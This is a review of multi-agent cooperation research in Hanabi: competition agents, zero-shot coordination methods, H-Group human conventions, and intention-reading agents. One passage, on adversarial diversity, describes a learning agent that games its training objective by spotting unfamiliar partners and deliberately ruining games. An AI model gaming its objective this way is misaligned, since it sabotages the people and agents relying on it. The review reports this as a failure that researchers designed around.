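Entrants did not know which seven agents their entries would play with. But they had the organisers' software, which included many published rule-based agents, and they could test their entries online with a different set of partners.

Bard and colleagues count only three submissions and two sample agents. The organisers give results for three agents, one of which, thunder, was the random player under another name.

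| Agent | Mirror track | Mixed track |
|---|---|---|
| James Goodman | 20.57 | 13.24 |
| New York University | 17.52 | 12.85 |
| Random moves | 1.27 | 5.12 |

*Evolving Agents for the Hanabi 2018 CIG Competition* (Canaan, Togelius and colleagues, 2018) describes the runner-up, a program that followed a fixed list of rules. A genetic algorithm chose the rules and their order by repeatedly varying the best lists found so far.

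The 2019 competition allowed a full second per move and added a learning track, where agents kept their memory between games and saw a label for each partner, so they could recognise one they had met before. Canaan and colleagues say Goodman won again in 2019 but do not give that year's scores.

### How the 2018 winner worked

Goodman's program used Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible continuations and spends most of its time on the moves that have done best so far. The usual version for games with hidden information fills in the unknown cards at random before each simulation. Goodman (2019) explains why this fails in Hanabi in *Re-determinizing Information Set Monte Carlo Tree Search in Hanabi*.

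Suppose Alice is using search to choose her move, and Barry holds a playable red 2. She has to guess her own cards, but she can see Barry's, so every simulation uses his real hand. When the simulated Barry plays the red 2, it always works. The search therefore predicts that he will play it whether or not Alice gives him a hint, which makes hints look worthless.

Goodman solved this by redrawing Barry's hand whenever it is Barry's turn in the simulation, using only cards that fit the hints Barry has received. If Barry now plays the same card without a hint, it might turn out to be a yellow 5 and lose the team a life. After a hint, the redrawn card is more likely to be playable, so the search can measure the hint's value. However, the simulation then continues as if Barry had played the yellow 5, even though Alice knows he doesn't hold it, which Goodman acknowledges as a theoretical weakness.

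Redrawing the cards helped little on its own. With four players and three seconds per move, it raised the average score from 3.9 to 5.2 when the program considered every legal move and finished its simulations with random moves. Goodman then limited the search to moves suggested by nine rules and used van den Bergh's strategy to finish the simulations. With these changes, the usual search averaged 9.0 points and the search with redrawing averaged 19.8. The average rose by another point when the program used the convention that a hint touching a single card in the next player's hand means that card is playable. To meet the 40-millisecond limit, Goodman trained a small neural network on slower games to estimate the final score, so the program did not have to simulate games to the end.

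The mixed-track entry did not redraw its partners' cards, because it did not search over their moves at all. It predicted them from a list of ten policies. Eight were published strategies, and Goodman had written the other two. After each move $m$, the program updated the probability of every policy $k$:

$$P(k \mid m) = \frac{P(m \mid k)\,P(k)}{\sum_j P(m \mid j)\,P(j)}.$$

For example, suppose the partner is either IGGI, which discards its oldest card, or Cautious, which discards a random one but is otherwise identical. If the two are equally likely at first and the partner discards the oldest of five unidentified cards, the probability that it is IGGI rises to $1/(1 + 0.2)$, or 83%. After a second such discard, it is 96%.

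Goodman's program could not calculate $P(m \mid k)$ exactly, so it used a second network, trained on 1,000 games between the ten policies, to estimate it. The program started by heavily favouring one of Goodman's own policies, giving each of the others a weight of only $e^{-40}$. A single move could change a policy's weight by at most a factor of a million, so it took at least three moves to overcome this bias. Goodman calls the bias "rather arbitrary", but it worked better than equal starting weights.

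### Why the mixed track was easier than it looked

Most of the seven unknown partners were already familiar to the entrants. Four were on Goodman's list of ten policies, and five were in the published pool that Canaan and colleagues had used to evolve their mixed-track agent. Only two, called Evolved and Handcrafted, were new, and the organisers had built both from the rules in their own software.

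| Partner | Goodman | Canaan and colleagues | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved | 18.71 | 18.06 | 7.68 |
| Piers | 18.09 | 17.57 | 6.89 |
| Van den Bergh | 17.54 | 17.10 | 6.93 |
| IGGI | 17.15 | 17.20 | 7.08 |
| Internal | 13.10 | 13.72 | 4.52 |
| Handcrafted | 4.61 | 3.01 | 1.00 |
| Flawed | 3.48 | 3.31 | 1.71 |

Goodman's program, which tried to identify its partner, did only slightly better than a fixed set of rules. More than half of its overall lead came from games with Handcrafted, which plays cards as if every hint were part of a finesse and does very badly even with its own copies. The results with Flawed are more informative. Flawed plays recklessly when it knows little about its cards, but Walton-Rivers and colleagues designed it so that a partner who understands this can prevent it by giving plenty of hints. Although Flawed was on Goodman's list, the program scored only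 0.17 points more with it than the fixed rules did. The organisers concluded that modelling partners did not seem to have helped, although they thought the choice of partners might be the reason.

Partial scoring also hid failures. In two-player games, the random agent averaged 1.79 points in the mixed track, but in the strict-scoring experiments by Canaan and colleagues, it never averaged more than 0.02 with any partner. Its mixed-track average rose to 7.45 in five-player games, because four competent partners could score several points before it lost the team's last life. Bard and colleagues doubted that Goodman's approach would work as well with agents such as ACHA, which were not built from published rules.

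### Removing arbitrary conventions

Later researchers tried to stop agents from learning arbitrary codes in the first place. Other-Play, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2020, relabels the colours at random during training. Where Alice sees red, Barry might see green, and where she gives a yellow hint, he might receive a blue one. If $\phi$ is a random relabelling, the agents maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\big[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\big]$$

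instead of $J(\pi_1, \pi_2)$. The rules of Hanabi treat all colours alike, so relabelling does not affect ordinary play. But a convention such as "yellow means play your newest card" now works only when yellow happens to keep its name, and the agents have no reason to learn it.

In a variant of the lever game, nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9. Ordinary self-play settles on one of the nine, but strangers who each pick one of them at random match only one time in nine. Other-Play leads both players to choose the tenth lever because it is the only one they can tell apart from all the others.

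Relabelling colours removes only conventions that depend on which colour is which. Canaan and colleagues give the example of "any colour hint means play your fifth card", which works under every relabelling, but another training run could just as well have produced the same rule for the fourth card. Relabelling also requires the designer to know which features of the game are interchangeable.

Off-Belief Learning does not need this information. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), who introduced it in *Off-Belief Learning*, changed how agents interpret the past. An agent at level 1 learns to play as if all earlier moves had been random. An agent at level 2 treats them as if a level-1 agent had made them, and so on. For a hidden card $f$ and a single past move $a$, the belief at level $k$ is

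$$B_k(f \mid a) \propto \pi_{k-1}(a \mid f)\,P(f),$$

where $\pi_0$ moves at random.

In the opening from Board Game Arena, Carla knew that her newest card was blue, and two of the seven blue cards it could be were 1s. A random player would be about equally likely to give the blue hint whichever card it was. At level 1, her chance of a successful play is therefore still two in seven, or 29%. A level-1 Alice doesn't move at random, though. Her partner plays a card only when the literal content of hints makes it look safe, so she mostly gives hints about cards that can be played soon. Suppose she would give the blue hint 60% of the time if the card is a 1 and 10% of the time otherwise. Carla's chance at level 2 is then

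$$\frac{2 \times 0.6}{2 \times 0.6 + 5 \times 0.1} \approx 71\%,$$

and she can reasonably play the card. She has arrived at a useful convention without an arbitrary choice. Every run starts from the same random player, so separate runs should develop much the same conventions at each level.

Any-Play (Lucas and Allen, 2022) gives one player a randomly chosen style of play and rewards it for making the style recognisable. Its partner is not told the style but still has to score well. The method is meant to produce an agent that can cope with many conventions, whereas Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning are designed to make all agents learn the same ones.

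### Three scores for the same agent

*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) compared these methods before testing some of the agents with people. Each agent in a pool of publicly available agents played 125 two-player games with every other. The table gives average scores for agents paired with a copy of themselves, with agents from other runs of the same method, and with other kinds of agent. The Other-Play and Any-Play agents also trained on card prediction. HolmesBot is a simpler relative of SmartBot.

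| Agent | Own copy | Other runs | Other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 21.27 | 21.17 | 12.54 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.43 | 23.30 | 14.82 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.17 | 23.93 | 13.54 |
| Other-Play | 23.90 | 23.00 | 16.40 |
| Any-Play | 23.13 | 22.00 | 16.13 |
| SmartBot | 23.29 | – | 10.39 |
| HolmesBot | 20.68 | – | 6.20 |
| Random moves | 1.18 | – | 1.64 |

Siu and colleagues probably used partial scoring. Their random agent averaged 1.18 points when paired with a copy of itself, which exactly matches the two-player figure from the 2018 competition. Strict scoring would have given it about zero. If so, the scores in the last column would be lower under strict scoring.

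All three learning methods solve the problem shown in the 2019 cross-table. Their agents lose at most a little over a point when they play with agents from other training runs. Off-Belief Learning does best, losing only 0.24 points at level 4, but the same level-4 agent loses more than ten points when it plays with other kinds of agent.

The partners in the middle column have learned to interpret moves in the same way. A level-4 agent assumes that earlier moves came from a level-3 agent. This assumption is nearly right for a partner from another level-4 run, but it can be badly wrong for SAD or SmartBot. Going from level 2 to level 4 raises the score with copies by 0.7 points but lowers it with other kinds of agent by 1.3, plausibly because higher-level agents read more into each hint, which helps only if the partner intended that meaning. Level-1 agents read almost nothing into hints, and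 they also do worse than level-2 agents with other kinds of agent, perhaps because they miss signals that many of those partners share.

Scores in individual games can differ widely from these averages. Level 4's scores with other kinds of agent have a spread of 8.2 points, compared with 1.2 when it plays with copies of itself. If half the games ended with about 22 points and half with about 5, they would have about this average and spread. The agent may work well with some partners and fail almost completely with others, rather than being mediocre with all of them.

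The results in the last column also depend heavily on which agents are in the pool, as Siu and colleagues point out. Their list contains 20 agents, counting versions with and without card prediction separately. Eight of these are SAD or agents built on it, including the Other-Play and Any-Play agents. Other-Play is therefore paired with many closely related agents, which may partly explain why it beats Off-Belief Learning in this column.

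The mix of partners in the pool can change which agent scores higher. Suppose agent X averages 22 points with learned partners and 8 with hand-written ones, while agent Y averages 16 and 14. If three-quarters of the pool are learned agents, X scores higher overall, 18.5 to 15.5. If only a quarter are, Y does, 14.5 to 11.5. Results from different pools are therefore not directly comparable, and for a fair test, researchers should publish the score for every pairing as well as the average.

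### Building a more varied pool

*Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* proposes publishing a procedure that produces a new but comparable pool of test partners each time. This is a compromise between using public partners, which developers can tailor an agent to, and secret ones, which prevent anyone else from repeating the test.

The procedure sorts rule-based agents by how often they give a hint when they have a token and how much information they have about the cards they play. Each scale has 20 steps, making 400 combinations. An evolutionary search tests a million lists of rules and keeps the best one for each combination. Three separate searches each filled 310 or 311 of the 400 combinations. The agents averaged 10 points when playing with copies of themselves, and the best scored 20.4. Agents for the same combination from different searches chose the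 same move 62% of the time, so a new search produces a similar but not identical pool.

All these agents follow rules from a single collection, however, so the pool contains nothing like ACHA's colour codes. *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi* (2023), by Cui, Lupu and colleagues, describes a way to get variety from learning agents. Simply rewarding a new agent for scoring well with its own copy and badly with existing agents lets it watch for signs of an unfamiliar partner and deliberately ruin the game, without learning a new way to play. Cui and colleagues avoid this by building on Off-Belief Learning. They penalise the agent for scoring well with existing agents in imagined continuations of a game, where it cannot tell from the earlier moves which partner it is about to face. The resulting agents have distinct but reasonable styles, and other researchers can use them as test partners.

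Training with unfamiliar styles does not automatically make an agent flexible. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained Rainbow with one or more rule-based partners. The resulting agents reached reasonable scores with those partners but played badly with copies of themselves, and most played well only with the partners they had trained with. One training partner, however, led Rainbow to a much more general policy. The choice of training partners may therefore matter more than their number.

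### Adapting to a new partner

An agent could also carry several strategies and choose one after watching its partner. *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi* tested this with the evolved pools. For every combination of habits, the researchers worked out which agent made the best partner. They then compared three players:

- The **generalist** always used the single strategy that worked best across the whole pool.
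- The **adaptive player** estimated its partner's habits during play and switched to the matching strategy.
- The **oracle** did the same, but the researchers told it the partner's true habits.

The oracle, which knew its partner's habits, averaged 12.72 points, about 0.7 more than the generalist's 12.04. The adaptive player, which tried to work those habits out, averaged only 10.35, about 1.7 less than the generalist.

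The adaptive player misjudged its partners even though it kept records over 1,000 games with each one. A partner's habits depend on who it is playing with, and the researchers had measured each agent's habits in games with its own copy. An agent that plays any card it considers likely to fit will seem well informed when its partner gives good hints and reckless when its partner gives poor ones. In the run that the researchers checked, the player's estimate of how much partners knew about the cards they played was off by 0.27 on average, more than five steps on the 20-step scale, so it chose strategies suited to different partners.

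The sample games in the 2019 ad hoc challenge would not solve this alone, because they also show the partner playing with copies of itself. They do show which hints the partner gives and how it expects others to respond, which is more useful than a summary of its habits. By 2020, the same researchers knew of no published agent that used the sample games.

In *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, Nekoei and colleagues (2023) measured how quickly learning agents improve when they keep training with a new partner. Agents designed for zero-shot coordination did poorly with partners trained by other methods and needed millions of turns to adapt, whereas ten sample games contain fewer than 900. In most cases, plain independent Q-learning agents adapted as quickly as agents trained with Off-Belief Learning. A method that makes separate training runs agree may therefore not help an agent learn an unfamiliar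 convention.

The text-based agent R3D2, from *A Generalist Hanabi Agent*, plays in teams of any size and needs no extra training with a new partner. It cooperated successfully with agents from several other learning methods, even though those agents could not cooperate with each other. Unlike those agents, R3D2 uses a language model and trained on several team sizes, and either difference could have helped. Its partners in these tests were programs that had learned Hanabi by playing with copies of themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how R3D2 would play with partners who learned the game in some other way.

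## Written conventions of expert players

Like separately trained agents, two good Hanabi players may read the same hint differently. Many serious players solve this problem by writing down their conventions and teaching them to newcomers. The best-known system belongs to the H-Group, a community that began in February 2016 and plays on hanab.live. According to its *About* page, members agreed on their conventions before each game and started documenting them as the list grew.

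### How players learn the system

The H-Group keeps its documents in a public code repository that outsiders can contribute to, and announces changes on its chat server. It has around 100 members, some of whom rarely play, according to its *How to Join Games*. Newcomers start with *The Beginner's Guide*, which takes about an hour and covers eight basic strategies. They can then ask for a "level 1" game, in which experienced players leave out everything more advanced. After each game, the players review the moves together and discuss what they should have done.

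The H-Group's numbered levels run up to 25. Level 4 adds ways to protect a card without touching it, and level 11 adds bluffs, which the group recommends only after 100 to 200 games. By level 25, players can even send a message through the order in which they play their playable cards. The group's *Intro & Warning* tells new players not to rush, because mistakes caused by the extra complexity often outweigh the benefits of the advanced moves.

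Chen, who began learning the system in 2020, found that the level 2 conventions were enough to win (get a perfect score) more often than not, provided that nobody made many mistakes. Chen had first written "well over 80%" but withdrew the figure when an expert objected in the comments. The expert's group had played about 200 games with the most advanced conventions, and its best players had won around 80% to 83% of them. One three-player team had barely reached 90%. That is slightly better than the hat-guessing program WTFWThat did with search in three-player games, but a blog comment is weak evidence for such a close comparison.

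### The core rules

The H-Group calls hints "clues" and lays out each hand with the newest card on the left. Four rules do most of the work.

- **Default discard.** Players discard their oldest unhinted card, known as the chop. If they have a hinted card that they know is useless, they discard that first.
- **Play hints and save hints.** A play hint promises that the holder can play a card. A save hint tells the holder to keep one. The H-Group's *The Two Types of Clues* allows beginners no other kind, so a player who can give neither must discard.
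- **Focus.** Each hint is about one card, even if it touches several.
- **Good Touch Principle.** Players give hints only about cards that the team will eventually play. The other cards a hint touches should therefore be useful later, and nobody should hint both copies of the same card.

Players may save only the card on the chop, and only if it is a 5, a 2 or a critical card, which the H-Group defines as the last undiscarded copy. They save 5s and 2s with rank hints, and other critical cards with either colour or rank. They may not save a 2 if they can see its other copy in another player's hand, unless both copies are on the chop. A hint that focuses on any other card must be a play hint.

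*进阶1*, a Chinese community's copy of the level 1 rules, gives the full procedure for finding the focus. A "new" card is one that no earlier hint has touched.

1. If the hint touches no new cards, the focus is the leftmost card it touches.
2. If it touches one new card, that card is the focus.
3. If it touches several new cards and one is on the chop, the focus is the chop.
4. If it touches several new cards and none is on the chop, the focus is the leftmost new card.

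In the opening from Board Game Arena, Alice's blue hint touched only Carla's newest card. Under these rules it had to be a play hint, so Carla could have counted on the card being a blue 1. Based on the hint's literal content alone, the chance of that was two in seven.

The rules also affect the order in which players should give hints. In an example from the H-Group's *Level 12*, nobody has played a card yet and Barry holds, from newest to oldest, green 4, red 1, red 3, blue 2 and blue 1. Alice could point out both 1s with a single hint, but the team would probably need another hint for the blue 2, and Barry would probably discard the red 3. It is better for her to hint red now and blue later, which secures four cards with two hints. The red hint focuses on the red 1 because neither red card is on the chop, and the blue hint focuses on the blue 1 because that card is on the chop. If she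 hinted blue first, the red 3 would become Barry's oldest unhinted card, and he would take a later red hint as a signal to play the 3.

### The finesse

A finesse uses one hint to get two cards played, including one that no hint has touched. The H-Group's *The Finesse* gives an example where the red stack is at 2. Barry's newest card is the red 3, and he has no hinted cards. Carla has a red 4, which is not on her chop. Alice gives Carla a red hint that touches only the 4.

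The hint tells Carla to play a card that does not fit yet, so it looks like a mistake. But Barry moves before Carla. He plays his newest card without knowing anything about it from earlier hints, and it is the red 3. Carla then plays the red 4. If only the red 1 and 2 had left the players' hands and Barry could see no red 3, his newest card could be any of 38 cards, two of them red 3s. Based on the literal content of hints alone, it would have about a 5% chance of being a red 3.

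Each player has to hold several beliefs for this to work.

**Alice** must believe that:

- Barry will notice that the red 4 does not fit and will trust that she has seen this too.
- He has no hinted card that he could mistake for the missing 3.
- Carla will take his response into account before she plays.

**Barry** must believe that:

- Alice meant the hint as a play hint, so she must know where the red 3 is.
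- No other player has a hinted red 3, so it is his, and by convention it is his leftmost unhinted card.
- Carla will misplay the red 4 if he does nothing, because she will take it for a 3.

**Carla** must believe that:

- Her card could be either the second red 3 or the red 4, since she can see a red 3 in Barry's hand.
- Barry can see which it is and knows the convention.
- He would play an unhinted card at this moment only if Alice's hint required it, so hers is the 4.

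Carla's last step involves three people's minds. She works out what her card is from what Barry thought Alice meant.

When one player doesn't know the finesse, the damage depends on which player it is. If Barry doesn't know it and discards, Carla concludes that she has the red 3 and plays the 4, which loses a life and one of the two red 4s. If only Carla doesn't know it, the team may still succeed, because she knows that her red card is supposed to be playable, and it is by the time she plays it. If Alice doesn't know it, she may give the red hint only to be informative, and Barry will play a card at random.

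### Prompts and bluffs

If Barry instead has a card he knows is a 3, but doesn't know its colour, Alice's red hint to Carla prompts him to play that card. Players always look for a matching hinted card before an unhinted one, and if several match they start from the left. Alice therefore can't use the finesse if Barry's hinted 3 is, say, blue and his red 3 is unhinted, because he would play the blue card first.

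A bluff uses the same hint to get an unrelated card played. In the example from the H-Group's *Level 11*, all five stacks have reached 2. Carla again has the red 4, but Barry's newest card is the blue 3. Alice gives Carla the red hint. Barry assumes that he has the red 3 and plays his newest card, which is playable anyway. Carla realises that Alice was bluffing, because a blue card does not lead to a red one. Her own card must be one step away from playable, so she knows it is the red 4 and keeps it for later.

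| Move | Barry's situation | What Barry plays | What Carla does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finesse | Unhinted red 3, no matching hinted card | His newest card, rightly expecting the red 3 | Plays the red 4 |
| Prompt | Red 3 that he knows is a 3 | The hinted 3 | Plays the red 4 |
| Bluff | Unhinted blue 3, no matching hinted card | His newest card, wrongly expecting the red 3 | Keeps the red 4 |

The bluff depends on Barry's false belief, so the H-Group limits who can create one and how long it can last. Alice may bluff only the next player, and only if that player will respond on the next turn. Barry should always assume a finesse if one is possible. Once he has played, everyone checks whether his card connects to the hint, and if this is unclear they assume a bluff. According to the H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet*, it must be certain that Barry would play the card even if he had never heard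 of bluffs. Carla does need to know about them, because otherwise she would probably mistake her red 4 for the red 3 and misplay it.

The group bans bluffs that imitate a prompt, and its example shows why. In a four-player game, the red and blue stacks have reached 1, and Barry has a card he knows is a 2. Alice gives Dev a red hint that touches a red 3. Barry concludes that his 2 must be red and plays it. It is actually the blue 2, which is also playable. Carla, who is next, sees nothing unusual in Barry playing a hinted card. But nobody has played the red 2 yet, so she concludes that her newest card is the red 2. She plays it and loses the only blue 5. Barry and Carla both reasoned correctly from the convention, but they reached false beliefs, and the team loses a life and its chance of a perfect score.

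### Other systems and other tables

The H-Group's conventions are not universal, even among experts. In the *can there be a way for beginners to learn how to play* thread on Board Game Arena's forum, a player recommends the H-Group's guide but warns that most people on that site use a different system. The two systems overlap, but players there do not apply the chop-focus rule to colour hints, and newcomers who do can expect to be corrected. MIT ESP's class handout *X15728 Hanabi II Splash 2023* (2023) borrows ideas from the H-Group but says its convention is not exactly compatible with the H-Group's.

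Small differences between conventions can cause a misplay. Referential Sieve, a rival system, also has prompts, but the guide *level 2* assigns them to the rightmost matching card instead of the leftmost. If Barry has two hinted blue cards, an H-Group player and a Sieve player would expect him to play different ones. Simpler hints also differ in meaning between the systems. In Referential Sieve, a colour hint can mean that the card to the left of the one it touches is playable.

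Players who use the same system do not all play alike. Dizdarević and colleagues say the games they collected from hanab.live follow H-Group conventions, but stress that players learn different parts of the system and mix them according to their own skill.

Many people play without a written system. In *The Hidden Rules of Hanabi*, Sidji and colleagues (2023) observed three groups of mixed skill. They attributed the groups' success to how players handled the physical cards, coordinated their play, established roles and kept renegotiating the rules. They argue that earlier accounts, which explained human skill purely by theory of mind, had missed these practices. Three groups are too few to show how common each practice is, but the study suggests that a stranger at the table can do better than a stranger in a simulation because the players can repair their conventions as they go. The H-Group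 does something similar, but more formally, in its reviews after each game.

### Conventions as actions for learning agents

Researchers have also given human conventions to agents directly. *Augmenting the action space with conventions to improve multi-agent cooperation in Hanabi* (Bredell et al., 2025) adds them to the moves that a learning agent can choose. Each convention is a sequence of actions that spans several turns and several players, and it succeeds only if the other players opt in. A finesse, for example, consists of Alice's hint, Barry's play and Carla's play. An agent that explores one move at a time would rarely find all three by chance, but an agent given the convention can try the sequence as a unit.

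Bredell and colleagues report significant improvements in self-play and cross-play for several team sizes. The cross-play result is encouraging, but it does not show that the agents could work out an unfamiliar partner's conventions, because the researchers gave them a shared set to choose from.

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) steers only one of two agents towards a convention and tests whether this improves the team's coordination. One convention is to prioritise hints that save 5s. Another is to make discards predictable by discarding the chop, defined here as the newest unhinted card. The H-Group's chop is the oldest unhinted card, so an agent that learned this version would discard from the wrong end of its hand for an H-Group partner.

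### Comparison with hat-guessing

A hat-guessing code such as HatBot's takes less memorising than the full H-Group system. The code consists of a table of eight numbers, a list of priorities and some arithmetic, while the H-Group system has 25 levels with many exceptions. But people can start using some of the H-Group's conventions after an hour and add the rest gradually, whereas they have to learn a whole hat code before they can use it.

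A newcomer could also work out some of the H-Group's rules, much as Carla could work out why Alice gave her the blue hint. If Alice points out a 5 that its holder is about to discard, she probably wants the holder to keep it. Chen writes that the group requires its strategies to be "intuitive and easy to remember". A newcomer would have no similar way to guess that a rank hint to the first partner stands for zero.

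The contrast weakens at higher levels, where some rules are nearly as arbitrary as a hat code. In the H-Group's *Level 4*, a player who has several 1s should play the oldest first. Skipping one signals the next player to protect the card on their chop, and skipping two signals the player after that to do the same. A newcomer might notice the odd order but could hardly guess its meaning. Some later moves signal the next player to play their second, third or fourth unhinted card, depending on the type of hint.

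H-Group conventions cope better than hat codes with some errors, because the literal content of a poor hint is still true and useful, while a wrong hint in a hat code misleads every partner. The group also has rules for limiting the damage. Suppose Barry wrongly thinks that a hint told him to protect his oldest card. His partners can tell from his next discard, and from then on they treat that card as safe. Barry must keep protecting it even after he notices his mistake, because his partners may have stopped worrying about it. The exception is when his next discard is a critical card, which suggests that nobody meant him to protect anything. One misunderstanding can still lead the next player into another, as the failed finesse and the forbidden bluff show.

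### Evidence of theory of mind or a replacement for it

Bard and colleagues treat advanced conventions as evidence of theory of mind, and add that conventions allow further reasoning about beliefs and intentions. Canaan and colleagues say conventions can develop from players' attempts to see the game from each other's perspective.

The H-Group's examples support this view. In one, the players must give every available play hint and save hint before anyone makes the first discard. Alice discards although Carla has a red 2 on her chop. Barry, who has three hinted 2s, concludes that one of them is the other red 2, since Alice would otherwise have saved Carla's. Alice and Dev can follow this reasoning, but Carla can't, because she doesn't see her own card. The others then have to remember that Barry has learned something about his hand and that Carla doesn't know he has.

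But conventions can replace this kind of reasoning. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) points out that competitive players learn their conventions from a community. Someone who has learned the finesse can follow the rule of playing their leftmost unhinted card when the hinted card doesn't fit and no hinted card can fill the gap. Chen found that interpreting hints became more automatic with practice, which left more attention for strategy. The H-Group even advises players not to assume by default that a partner has worked out something others don't know. In the example with the red 2, the simple rule is to ignore most of the difference between what the players know.

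The two readings fit different parts of the game. Whoever invented the bluff probably had to predict what Barry would do with a false belief, but a player today can look up when it works. Rules cannot cover every situation, though. In its advice on context, the H-Group calls its conventions defaults that players should break when necessary, and tells players to ask why a partner gave a hint now and not earlier. Players most need to consider each other's reasons when a partner does something the rules do not explain.

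The bluff could help to distinguish following learned rules from reasoning about what other players think. A tester could teach Carla the finesse but not the bluff, and then have Alice bluff Barry. If Carla only follows the rules she knows, she will probably play her red 4 too early. If she asks why Barry played an unhinted blue card, she may realise that he expected it to be the red 3, and that Alice knew he would. She would then keep the 4 without having been taught to.

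## Implied meaning in hints

In that test, the literal content of Alice's hint is only that one of Carla's cards is red and the others are not. Whether Carla keeps her red 4 depends on how far she also considers why Alice gave the hint and what Alice expected Barry to conclude from it.

Researchers label these steps differently. *LLM-Hanabi* tells language models that first-order theory of mind means understanding why a partner gave a hint, and second-order means understanding how the recipient will interpret a hint the player gives. *Don't Make the LLM Read the Graph* (2026) counts knowing what a partner knows as first-order, and knowing what the partner thinks the player knows as second-order. Studies of "second-order theory of mind" may therefore measure different abilities.

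Bard and colleagues distinguish between what a move does and why a player chose it, using an example much like this one. Barry holds the red 1 and the yellow 1, and only the red 1 can be played. Alice could tell him about his 1s or about his red card, and she chooses the red card. From the hint alone, Barry learns only the card's colour. But Alice would have little reason to mention the card if he couldn't play it, so he can take it to be the red 1. He may also suspect that she didn't name the rank because he holds another 1 that can't be played.

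In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), the philosopher Paul Grice described this kind of inference in ordinary conversation. If a driver has run out of petrol and a passer-by says "there's a garage round the corner", the passer-by implies that the garage is open. The driver can work this out by assuming that the passer-by is trying to help and is following certain maxims. The two of Grice's four maxims that matter most in Hanabi are relation (speakers should be relevant) and manner (they should not be obscure or ambiguous).

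On Grice's account, the listener works out the implication from what the speaker knows and wants, which is theory of mind. But a player who has only learned that "a hint means play this card" will usually reach the same conclusion. The two ways of reading a hint lead to different behavior when the usual reason for giving one is missing. Suppose the team has all eight tokens, so Alice may not discard, and she has no card she can safely play. She has to give a hint even if she has nothing useful to tell anyone. Carla will be more cautious than usual if she asks why Alice gave the hint, but she will play the card if she is only following the habit.

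### Agents that look for a reason

Osawa (2015), in *Solving hanabi*, used the game to study how players can learn about themselves from other people's reactions. A companion paper in Japanese, Osawa's *Estimation of Own State by Opponent's Behavior in Cooperative Game Hanabi*, describes an agent for two players that does this. It builds on the simpler Outer strategy, which plays cards that are certain to fit, discards cards that are certainly useless, and otherwise gives the partner new information, preferably about a playable card. If the partner has no playable card, the new agent first tries to find out more about its own hand:

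1. It lists every hand it could be holding.
2. It goes back to the position before its partner's last move. For each hand on the list, it works out what it would have done in the partner's place.
3. It removes every hand for which the answer differs from the partner's actual move.
4. It looks at which card appears most often in a given position among the remaining hands. If that card appears more than 2.5 times as often as the next most common one, the agent assumes that it has it.

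For example, suppose all the stacks are empty and the partner says that the agent's rightmost card is green. The partner is most likely to give this hint if the card is the green 1, so the agent assumes it is and plays it.

This reasoning raised the average score from 14.53 to 15.85 with partial scoring, in 100 simulated games with each strategy. However, the agent assumes its partner thinks exactly as it does. SPARTA later used the same kind of elimination with an agreed blueprint, and it could fail badly when a partner departed from it.

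*An Intentional AI for Hanabi* (Eger, Martens and Alfaro Córdoba, 2017) describes an agent designed to play with people and based on Grice's maxims of relation and manner. The Outer strategy often gives hints just because they add information. People look for a purpose in a hint, so if Outer tells someone about four unplayable red cards, that person may well play one.

Eger and colleagues' agent first assigns a goal to each card in its partner's hand: play, discard, keep, or discard if necessary. It then predicts how the partner would respond to every legal hint. It assumes the partner will play any hinted card that could be playable given what they know, discard any other hinted card that might be expendable (meaning another copy is still available), and leave the rest alone.

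The agent rejects a hint if it would lead the partner to play the wrong card or discard one that they should play or keep. Otherwise, the hint scores 3 points for every card the partner would correctly play, 2 for every useless card they would discard and 1 for every expendable one. The agent gives the highest-scoring hint if it scores at least 1 point.

Suppose the red stack is at 1, the other stacks are empty and nobody has discarded anything. Barry knows nothing about his hand, which is white 1, green 1, red 2, red 4 and green 5.

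| Hint to Barry | Predicted response | Points |
|---|---|---|
| White | Plays the white 1 | 3 |
| Green | Plays the green 1 and the green 5 | Rejected |
| Red | Plays the red 2 and the red 4 | Rejected |
| 1 | Plays the white 1 and the green 1 | 6 |
| 2 | Plays the red 2 | 3 |
| 4 | Discards the red 4 | 1 |
| 5 | Keeps the green 5 | 0 |

The agent therefore tells Barry about his 1s.

Eger and colleagues made two versions of the agent. Intentional uses this method only to give hints, and plays a card only when it is certain to fit. Full also interprets the hints it receives in the same way, so it plays the leftmost hinted card that could fit. In Carla's seat, it would have played the blue card even if her chance had been one in twenty instead of two in seven, because it never calculates the odds. Bouzy's "confidence" player made essentially the same assumption. Full's designers worked out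 a partner's reasons in advance and turned their conclusion into a rule, so Full does not work them out during the game.

Each pairing of the three agents played 10,000 simulated games with the same shuffles. The averages use partial scoring. Outer is the researchers' own version of Osawa's strategy.

| | Outer | Intentional | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer | 12.8 | 13.0 | 6.9 |
| Intentional | 13.0 | 12.6 | 14.6 |
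| Full | 6.9 | 14.6 | 17.1 |

Two Intentional agents tend to get stuck because each gives hints that imply more than the other acts on. The Full agent understands these hints and scores higher. It does very badly with the Outer agent, because Outer sometimes gives hints about random cards and Full treats those hints as instructions.

### What people made of these agents

Eger and colleagues recruited 224 people, mostly keen board-game players, through social media and two online gaming communities. Each person played a first game with one of the three agents, chosen at random, and didn't know which one it was. They could then play more games, each with another randomly chosen agent. Together they played 1,211 games.

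In the first games, people scored significantly higher with Intentional than with the other two agents. Games with Full had slightly higher scores at their peak but also many more low ones, and Full's advantage over Outer fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Over all the games, people did significantly better with Full than with Outer, and the difference between Full and Intentional was no longer significant.

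An agent's choice of hints made a clear difference to people from the first game. The benefit of having the agent also look for intentions in people's hints is less certain. The Full agent acts on any hint that could mean "play this", so a person who only wants to share information or save a card can easily cause a misplay.

People who thought an agent's play was more intentional also liked playing with it more (Kendall's rank correlation of 0.45) and thought it was better at the game (0.52). This doesn't show that they liked it because it seemed intentional, since people who had just had a good game may have given higher ratings on every question.

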